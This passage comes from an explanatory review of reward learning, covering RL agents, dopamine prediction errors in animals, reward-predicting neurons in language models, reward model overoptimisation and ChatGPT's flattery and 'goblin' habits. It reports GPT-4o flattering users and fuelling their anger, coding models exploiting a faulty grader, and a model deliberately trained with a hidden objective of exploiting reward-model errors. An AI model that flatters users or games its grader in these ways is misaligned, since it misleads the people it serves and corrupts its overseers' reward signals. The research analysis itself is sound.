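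| Model | Mismatch on held-out histories | Mismatch on two-stage agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| All stages, order ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |

The history clearly matters, since a model given only the last goal does much worse. The evidence that the method captures the effect of order is weaker, because ignoring order made almost no difference in the first test and only a modest difference in the second.

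Even a model that fitted separate feature values directly to each agent's choices would have a mismatch of 0.125, so Brown and Young's model, with its 57 shared numbers, comes fairly close to the limit for models of this kind. Their model identified the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut pairs, or 79% after excluding the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, so they don't measure how well it predicts new agents.

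All the agents used the same network design and PPO, and Brown and Young ran each training history only once. The ten numbers describe the agents' choices, and nobody has shown that the networks contain anything corresponding to them.

### The same reward, different internal distinctions

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to find a goal in a maze modelled on one used with mice, and examined their internal representations. The networks had the same reward and almost the same design, and both solved the maze. One learned by PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, and the other by DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

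Halvagal and colleagues measured how similar each network's internal activity was for two kinds of paired positions. In one kind, both positions call for the same action, such as turning left. In the other, both play the same part in the task. For example, in a two-by-two grid with the goal in the top right corner, the top left and bottom right squares are mirror images. Each is one step from the goal, but the first requires a move right and the second a move up.

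PPO's network represented positions similarly when they shared a best action, but not when they were mirror images. DQN's network did the reverse. Overlap between the two kinds of pairs can't explain the PPO result, because only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also mirror images.

DQN also reuses old experience, while PPO learns from what its current policy has just done. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third network with SARSA, which estimates future reward like DQN but learns from its current policy like PPO. Its internal activity resembled DQN's, so the difference between DQN's and PPO's activity probably came from their learning objectives. However, mirror-image positions in this maze also have the same expected reward, so DQN may have grouped them because it was learning to estimate that reward, without representing the symmetry itself.

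These results fit the CoinRun agent, which was also trained with PPO. In its training levels, reaching the coin never required a different action from reaching the right-hand end, so a network that grouped situations by action would have gained little from representing the coin separately. This is a conjecture, because Halvagal and colleagues didn't study CoinRun, and a network can represent a coin without acting on it.

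To see whether the difference affects later learning, Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games and then on another. Earlier training raised DQN's average score in five of the six combinations, though one gain was negligible, and DQN did much worse on Pong after learning Space Invaders. PPO's average score fell in five of the six. Many of these changes were small compared with the variation between runs, and the two algorithms also differ in other ways that could affect transfer. A direct test would be to make a PPO network represent mirror-image situations alike and see whether it then transfers better, which they leave for future work.

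## Reward predictions inside brains and language models

In the CoinRun agent, the critic predicted high reward near the end wall, while the policy simply moved the agent right. One part of a system can therefore predict reward without the system pursuing it. Researchers have found reward predictions in the brains of monkeys and rats and, more recently, in language models. The rat experiments give the clearest evidence that predicting a reward differs from being attracted to the signal that precedes it.

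### How the error moves from the reward to the cue

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it makes no prediction about when a reward will arrive. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s, updates its predictions from moment to moment. The value of a state is the total reward expected from then on, with later rewards discounted. At each step the learner calculates

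temporal-difference error = reward + discount × value of the next state − value of the current state

and changes the current state's value by a fraction of this error. A positive error means that things have turned out better than predicted. The learner doesn't have to wait until the end of the trial, because the value of the next state stands in for the rewards still to come.

Suppose a light comes on, a pause follows, and then juice worth 1 arrives. All values start at 0, each error changes a value by half the error's size, and the discount is 1, so delay costs nothing. The value before the light stays at 0, because nothing predicts when the light will come on. The table shows the error at each moment:

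| Trial | Light comes on | Pause begins | Juice is due |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, the juice is completely unexpected, which raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, reaching the pause is therefore better than expected, which gives the light a value of 0.25. The errors in each trial with juice add up to 1, but with practice they come earlier in the trial. If the juice doesn't arrive after this practice, the error is negative at the moment the juice was due.

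*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) used this theory to interpret recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on, and the juice no longer caused a burst. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its usual rate at the time the juice would have come.

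The bursts carried little information about the reward itself. A piece of apple and a drop of juice produced similar responses, and an unpleasant puff of air produced none. This would be expected if the neurons signalled a single number for how much better or worse things were than predicted. The model accounts for the timing of the dip by representing the light with a separate signal for each moment since it came on, each with its own weight. Schultz and colleagues conceded that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this.

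Recordings alone can't show that the signal causes learning. In later experiments, researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons with light just as a reward arrived, to mimic a prediction error. The cue then prompted a long-lasting increase in reward-seeking. But the signal could also motivate the animal. Schultz and colleagues describe rats that press bars to stimulate pathways associated with dopamine neurons, often in preference to food or sex. They also discuss models in which dopamine both adjusts predictions and directly influences the choice of actions. The monkey experiments couldn't separate these roles, because the cue light both predicted the juice and prompted the monkey to act.

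### Rats that approach the lever and rats that approach the food

In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) used differences between rats to separate prediction from attraction. A lighted lever came out for eight seconds, and when it retracted, a food pellet dropped into a tray. The rats didn't need to do anything to get the pellet. Most of the experiments used two lines of rats, one bred for strong reactions to a new environment and the other for weak ones.

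Rats from the first line learned to run to the lever and handle it, which psychologists call sign-tracking. Rats from the second line went to the tray as soon as the lever appeared, which is called goal-tracking. The two lines learned at the same rate, and rats that received the lever and food at unrelated times learned neither response, so the lever predicted food equally well for both lines. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* points out that expecting food can't by itself explain why a rat would handle a lever that does nothing.

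Flagel and colleagues then took away the food and let the rats make the lever appear for two seconds by poking their noses into a hole. Both lines poked more than rats for which the lever had never predicted food, but the effect was larger in the sign-trackers, which would therefore do something new just to see the cue. The statistical evidence for this difference was modest, with nine or ten rats in each group, but the researchers had found a similar difference in rats that had not been selectively bred.

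Dopamine release also differed between the two lines. In sign-trackers, the lever triggered more and more dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, while the food triggered less, as temporal-difference learning predicts. In goal-trackers, the food continued to trigger dopamine release and the response to the lever didn't grow, although these rats had learned that the lever signaled food.

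To test whether dopamine was necessary, Flagel and colleagues gave rats a dopamine-receptor blocker before each of the first seven sessions. The drug suppressed both responses. In the eighth session, without the drug, the goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as rats that had never received it, so they had learned the association while the drug was stopping them from showing it. The sign-trackers still didn't approach the lever.

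Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine helps to make a cue attractive rather than acting as a universal teaching signal. Later results complicate this. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that D1 dopamine receptors were necessary for learning both sign-tracking and goal-tracking, while D2 receptors were necessary only for sign-tracking. *Dopamine in the dorsal bed nucleus of stria terminalis signals Pavlovian sign-tracking* again found, in a different brain region, that the dopamine response shifted from the reward to the cue only in sign-trackers. But dopamine there also signalled prediction errors when the reward differed from what the rats expected, and this signal was stronger in goal-trackers. Goal-trackers therefore don't seem to lack prediction errors altogether.

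Two rats can predict the same pellet equally well while one is much more attracted to the lever than the other, and this is true whatever dopamine turns out to do. Knowing that a rat's brain predicts reward well is therefore not enough to tell which of the two it is.

### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for both value and temporal-difference errors inside language models. Many of their experiments used versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 that other researchers had trained with RLVR, in which a program checks the answers. They use "neuron" to mean one number in the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

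The researchers defined the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will get the right result. To estimate it, they trained a small two-layer network, called a probe, on the model's hidden states as it answered questions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and training minimized the temporal-difference error. They then tested the probe on the hidden state at the end of each new question, before the model began its answer.

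Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. On two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH500, the probe predicted success about as well after losing 99% of its inputs. They call the remaining inputs value neurons. They found similar results on coding and instruction-following tasks and in models from other families. A few neurons are therefore enough to make the prediction, though the others may hold the same information.

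#### Comparison with the model's stated confidence

Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons with other ways of predicting success in four models. One was to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 without trying to solve the problem. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four models on MATH500 and ARC, a set of science questions:

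| Predictor | MATH500 | ARC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value neurons | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Length of the question | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe on the full hidden state | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Probability of the likeliest first token | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Across both sets, value neurons averaged 0.67 and stated confidence averaged 0.52. So the hidden states contain information about success that the models' statements leave out. But the comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained on the results of earlier questions, while the models weren't trained to rate their confidence. Xu and colleagues also report the probe's score at whichever level of pruning worked best.

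The result for question length is harder to reconcile with the idea of an internal reward system. Length alone did almost as well as the value neurons on MATH500, and did better on both sets for the smallest model. Before the model starts writing, the probe may mostly be detecting how hard the question looks. The evidence is stronger once the answer is complete. In a separate test on different maths problems, the AUC at that point stayed mostly above 0.8.

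#### How they found the dopamine neurons

To measure prediction errors, Xu and colleagues had the model complete each answer several times from every paragraph break and counted how often it was right. If 30% of the completions succeed before a paragraph and 80% after it, that paragraph has an error of about +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the hidden states and used the same pruning procedure to identify the "dopamine neurons". One of them, neuron 1517 in the fifth layer, peaked when the model found a key step in a problem and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

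Single examples like this make the match look closer than it is overall. Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. Even then, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors in the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.28 over all layers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using the probe to choose each next paragraph from four candidates still raised average accuracy on MATH500 across three models to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choices.

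#### What happened when they switched neurons off

Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time of the 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tested, and to 1.2% in the worst case. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing neurons that a similar probe had selected for predicting the next token also made no difference. In one layer, zeroing value neurons reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8% but had little effect on two tests of factual recall.

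These neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but that doesn't show that the model reasons by using an estimate of reward. If they carried only such an estimate, it would be odd if losing them wiped out almost all the model's ability to do maths. They may also carry information about the problem itself, and early errors have more chances to spread in a chain of reasoning than in a short factual answer. In their conclusion, Xu and colleagues say the interventions confirm a specific tie to reward signals. But when discussing the experiments, they call the evidence preliminary and note that they might have selected different neurons with different training samples, or that the selected neurons might overlap with ones that simply have unusually large activity.

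Training on reward did not create the value neurons either. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons in the original Qwen model with the top 1% in each of two versions trained with RLVR. In each comparison, 28% to 29% of the neurons that appeared in at least one set appeared in both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance.

Xu and colleagues say that the names are analogies for computational roles, predicting value and predicting errors, and don't claim a biological correspondence. Dopamine can change the connections in a rat's brain, but nothing in these experiments suggests that the "dopamine neurons" adjust the model's parameters. In RLVR, a training algorithm outside the network does that.

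### From predicting success to caring about reward

Representing success can help a language model predict text, even if the model is never rewarded. For example, a derivation that is going wrong tends to continue differently from a sound one. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 70B on three simple reinforcement learning tasks presented in its prompt. Although the model had learned only to predict the next token, it had internal patterns that closely matched temporal-difference errors. Intervening on these patterns showed that the model used them to work out how much reward each action would bring.

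A training algorithm can also use a model's reward predictions. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a small probe predicts the expected reward from the model's internal states, and the algorithm uses the prediction as its baseline. A baseline only removes noise, so training doesn't push the model to raise the prediction unless the probe's output is also part of the reward. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found a probe that identified correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

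There is better evidence that a model's estimate of how it is doing can affect its behavior. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained in a maze made of emoji chosen to have no good or bad associations. The researchers found that the models' activity patterns for rewarded and punished paths were nearly opposite. Adding the punishment pattern during unrelated tasks made the models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more often and backtrack excessively. The researchers use "functional welfare" to mean how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals, and they make no claim about whether the models have experiences.

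This is stronger evidence than the result of switching off value neurons because the pattern changed behaviour in a specific direction instead of just removing an ability. But it doesn't show that the models wanted reward. The pattern had the same effects in models that had never been in the maze, and the effects largely persisted when supervised finetuning, which trains a model on examples, replaced reinforcement learning. An estimate that things are going badly could make a model give up on an approach, whatever its goal.

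To show that a model cares about reward, researchers would have to separate reward from success at the task. In Xu and colleagues' experiments a correct answer always earned the reward, so their value neurons might equally be tracking correctness. One test would be to tell a model that the answer key contains a mistake and see whether the neurons' activity follows the right answer or the answer marked as correct. If it follows the marked answer, the model is representing the grader, but it may still choose the right answer.

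Researchers could next test whether that representation affects the model's choice. They could raise the predicted score of one plan while leaving the model's other abilities intact, and see whether the model switches to that plan. Xu and colleagues suggest steering the value neurons as future work and describe any link to reward-seeking as a hypothesis that needs direct testing.

The nose-poke experiment suggests a further test. A model that cared about its score should do unfamiliar extra work to raise it, even when that work doesn't help with the task, and should stop when it learns that the score no longer depends on that work. Researchers can include this in behavioural tests of reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader.

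## Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not whether a reply to a worried user is kind, honest and useful. For such replies, developers need a signal based on people's judgements. Signals meant to make ChatGPT more pleasant to talk to have twice given it habits that OpenAI did not want. In April 2025 an update to the GPT-4o model flattered users so much that the company withdrew it, and from late 2025 newer models kept mentioning goblins.

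### How a reward model learns from comparisons

To train a reward model, developers usually show raters two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns these choices into scores:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, raters should choose A about 73% of the time. If a third reply, C, scores 0, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Adding 10 to every score would not change these predictions, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

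Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The formula gave A a 73% chance, so when a rater chooses A, the push to widen the gap between the scores has a strength of only 0.27. When a rater chooses B, the push to narrow the gap has a strength of 0.73. As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, less expected choices cause larger adjustments. The two pushes balance if raters choose A 73% of the time.

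The gap between two scores therefore reflects how often raters choose one reply over the other, not how much better it is. If 95 of 100 raters slightly prefer a version that opens with a compliment, the compliment adds 2.9 points. If only 60 choose the version without a serious factual error, because the others don't notice the error, getting the fact right adds 0.4.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

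Developers then train a policy to raise the reward model's score, usually with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of

log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

over the replies that the new model writes. If the starting model gave two replies equally often and the new one gives the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero.

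*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes a formula for the best policy under this penalty when the reward model is fixed. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score / penalty weight). Suppose the starting model gives a flattering reply once in a thousand times and a plain one otherwise, and the reward model scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. Under the best policy, the flattering reply rises to 0.7% of replies with a penalty weight of 1, and to 96% with a weight of 0.2.

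The KL penalty discourages all unusual replies, including unusually good ones. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on coding problems with a faulty grader, which accepted any test function the model wrote as long as it ran without an error. Without a penalty, the model exploited the flaw in 49.8% of its replies, and its true accuracy rose from 38.0% to 45.4%. An ordinary KL penalty eliminated the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

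### Optimizing a reward model too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves further from its starting point. They needed far more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, and then trained language models to raise a proxy's score.

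The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the formula

true reward = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain has vanished completely by about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

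| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4.0 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6.0 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.00 |
| 9.0 | 81 | −0.89 |

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy outside its ordinary range. For example, if longer answers are better in all the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Early in training, this improves answers that were too short. Later, the policy writes answers longer than any the reward model has seen, and the extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

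Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. A larger policy started with better answers but peaked at almost the same distance. In these experiments, the KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, although the researchers warned that this could depend heavily on their settings. Collecting fresh comparisons should help more. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and use fresh comparisons to train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts that the true reward will be higher by b × d × log k. At a distance of 4 in the table, two stages would raise it from 1.23 to 2.61. This assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, which the researchers had not tested.

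Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also described how their performance rose and then fell, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the shape is more certain than the exact equation. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

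Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one, in which the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and the KL divergence allowed)

where M is the number of comparisons. The idea is that training resembles picking the best of n replies. If their quality is normally distributed, the best one is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, and always picking it costs a divergence of roughly log n. But comparisons give information only about the replies they cover. Once the divergence exceeds about log M, the data can't support further selection, and the policy increasingly exploits the reward model's errors.

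Adding data therefore improves results very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels. For the smallest proxy, the square-root rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and plain log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. The square root's advantage was clearer for larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted existing replies and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in ordinary reinforcement learning.

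The practical change since 2022 is that developers should set the limit on drift based on how much data they have, and stop sooner when they have few comparisons. But all these experiments treat the gold reward as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup leaves out a second source of error, the difference between what raters choose and what people actually want. This error matters most for flattery, because people may really like being flattered.

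### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model then tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, as well as by complimenting them. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

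ChatGPT's training combines many reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because they can favour agreeable replies.

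Adding a signal can reverse the ranking of two replies even if the existing signals don't change. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have 30%, the honest reply scores 0.25 points higher overall. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply scores 0.25 points higher. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

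Other research supports the idea that approval can penalize caution. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that when simulated users rated a model's replies, hedging and deflection were associated with lower reward from users who wanted encouragement. In another setting, the reward mostly depended on how well a reply matched the user's beliefs. These are correlations across the replies the models happened to write, so they don't isolate the effect of any one feature.

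#### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged flattery. No test that counted towards the release decision measured flattery. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

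The A/B test was poor evidence on this point because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had started to reward. If users like flattery, both the training signal and the test will favour a more flattering model, and a larger test would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. The expert testers' judgement was less precise but more independent of user ratings.

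Another problem was that users rate replies immediately, before they find out whether the advice was any good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It said it would change how it collected feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

The company also began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or flaws in personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers.

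The explanation of what caused the flattery is still tentative. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model with only the user ratings removed. That experiment could show whether the other changes would have caused the flattery without the ratings.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI first investigated ChatGPT's mentions of goblins in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

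The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when, according to Gizmodo, some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation". OpenAI found an important clue in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

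Even a difference this large could still have come from the prompt alone, since an instruction to be playful may well produce some goblins. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs containing those words.

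#### From rewarded outputs to training data

OpenAI describes a loop that starts with a reward for playful style. During training, the model writes many replies, and some of the playful ones happen to mention a goblin. Training commonly credits a reply as a whole, so a good score makes goblins more likely along with the playful style. The next batch of replies then contains more goblins, so training reinforces more of them.

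The habit can then enter the training data, because developers reuse some of a model's replies as examples for supervised finetuning. If an example contains "goblin", finetuning makes the word more likely in that context without any further reward, whether or not it helped the reply. The finetuned model then starts its next round of reinforcement learning with a stronger habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and a search of its finetuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against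 mentioning them to the version in Codex, which reduces the mentions without changing what the model has learned.

The finetuning data may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI also tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the rewards applied only with the prompt. This suggests that the habit was already spreading within a single model before any of its replies became examples for another. Mentions could still have been far more frequent in one case than in the other, since a rise from 1% to 3% and one from 0.01% to 0.03% are both threefold.

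#### When a habit stays with its prompt

Zhao and colleagues studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions. They finetuned small open models on replies that always included the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each model, and then tested the models under other prompts. They did the same for three other behaviours, for 120 models in all. They measured narrowness, which is how often a behaviour appears under its training prompt minus how often it appears under the others.

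Training under some prompts kept the habit mostly confined to those prompts. With a playful mentor prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under the training prompt and 39.4% under others, a gap of only 16.6 points. Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from its usual state. The further a prompt moved it, the larger the later gap tended to be, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models they tested. They suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and that training under a prompt close to this default changes behaviour in all contexts.

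Earlier training can also make a habit spread. Average narrowness was 63.5 points without an earlier stage, but 4.8 when the researchers first trained a model on goblins without a system prompt and then again with one. Something similar may have happened in ChatGPT. If one model's goblins got into the general training data of the next, later rewards for a Nerdy personality could easily have affected its other conversations too. This is a guess, because the goblin experiments used supervised finetuning and much smaller models. In the group's reinforcement learning experiment, cheating spread without an earlier training stage, and it was about as common under a prompt that forbade it as under the one used in training.

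Zhao and colleagues also tried to keep a habit from spreading by penalizing only changes in how the model responds without a system prompt, rather than all changes. Goblin mentions outside the training prompt fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. In the coding experiment, the same approach cut cheating to 0.2% or less and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The penalty limits where the model applies a bad lesson, or stops it from finding the exploit, but the reward is as faulty as before.

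A style can also spread to places where it causes errors. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model learning to write software tools. At first, code with several helper functions passed more tests, so the model wrote more of it. By the sixth training step it was writing elaborate helpers, but the name it declared for the tool no longer matched any function in the code. The problem was hard to detect from the overall reward, because the same style had earlier appeared alongside good work.

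### Why a grader might reward wording

OpenAI did not explain why the Nerdy reward favoured goblins. The grader may have responded to particular words more than to playfulness. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that a small difference in design can affect how much a reward model depends on wording.

They compared two reward model designs that start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons. An explicit reward model adds an output that calculates a score from the model's internal representation of the whole reply. An implicit reward model has no such output. Its score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's current probability and its probability at the start of training. Direct alignment methods train implicit reward models.

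In one experiment, both designs learned from four handwritten replies of each type to score agreement with a statement above disagreement. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to favour particular words, and training had lowered their scores for other ways of expressing agreement.

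This can happen because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, even though both express agreement. An explicit model can raise its score for both if it represents them similarly. Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good replies as well as recognize them. They trained both designs to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models were 99.3% accurate on new examples but couldn't produce a single correct route.

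The differences were smaller with realistic data. The table shows how often each design agreed with the preferred reply after training on general conversations:

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---:|---:|
| New conversations | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit design handled new wording better, but its accuracy also dropped, and it did worse on new subjects. Superficial cues can therefore mislead both designs. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters. OpenAI did not say what kind of grader produced the Nerdy reward.

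A similar paraphrase test could help explain the goblins. OpenAI compared different outputs for the same task, and those with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Researchers could take a highly scored reply, replace the goblin with an equally playful image, and score it again. A large drop in the score would mean that the grader was rewarding the goblin itself.

### A learned preference or a habit of wording

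The two episodes need different remedies. Users may really have preferred flattering replies, so a more accurate model of their ratings could have made GPT-4o flatter them more. OpenAI needed a different balance of signals, or ratings that reflected how advice turned out. Nobody asked for goblins, so a reward that measured playfulness better might have prevented them. Mentions of goblins were also easy to count once someone thought to look, whereas flattery can be worded in almost any way. Yet restoring an older model removed the flattery within days, while the goblins persisted after the personality that had produced them was gone.

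A model that has learned a preference should pursue the same result by different means. GPT-4o's behaviour partly fits this. It supported users' doubts, anger and impulses, which require different words and sometimes opposite advice. These replies all sided with the user, so the model had learned more than a set of compliments. But it may have learned simply to agree, without any aim of winning approval. To tell these apart, researchers could test the model with users who say they dislike praise and want harsh criticism of a plan. A model that sought approval would criticize the plan, while one that had only learned to agree would keep supporting it.

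The evidence suggests that the goblins were a verbal habit. They appeared as decoration in metaphors, and finetuning on text that contained them could pass them on. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the tics, so the habit covered a family of words, but this doesn't show that the model had a goal. Forbidding all these creatures would be a more informative test. If the model simply wrote plainer sentences, it probably had only a verbal habit. If it used other odd animals instead, or changed the subject so that it could mention them, a preference would be more plausible.

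OpenAI's accounts give no evidence that either model thought about what its grader would reward. Ordinary reinforcement could have produced both behaviours even if neither model had any beliefs about a grader. Testing for reward-seeking requires a model that has such beliefs, and one experiment instilled them by training a model on descriptions of known errors in reward models.

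## The language model trained to please a biased reward model

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a language model beliefs about its grader. They taught the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that reward models make 52 particular errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held back the other five as a test.

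The errors were all invented. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to any recipe that contains chocolate and lower scores to health advice that recommends seeing a doctor.

### How to implant a belief

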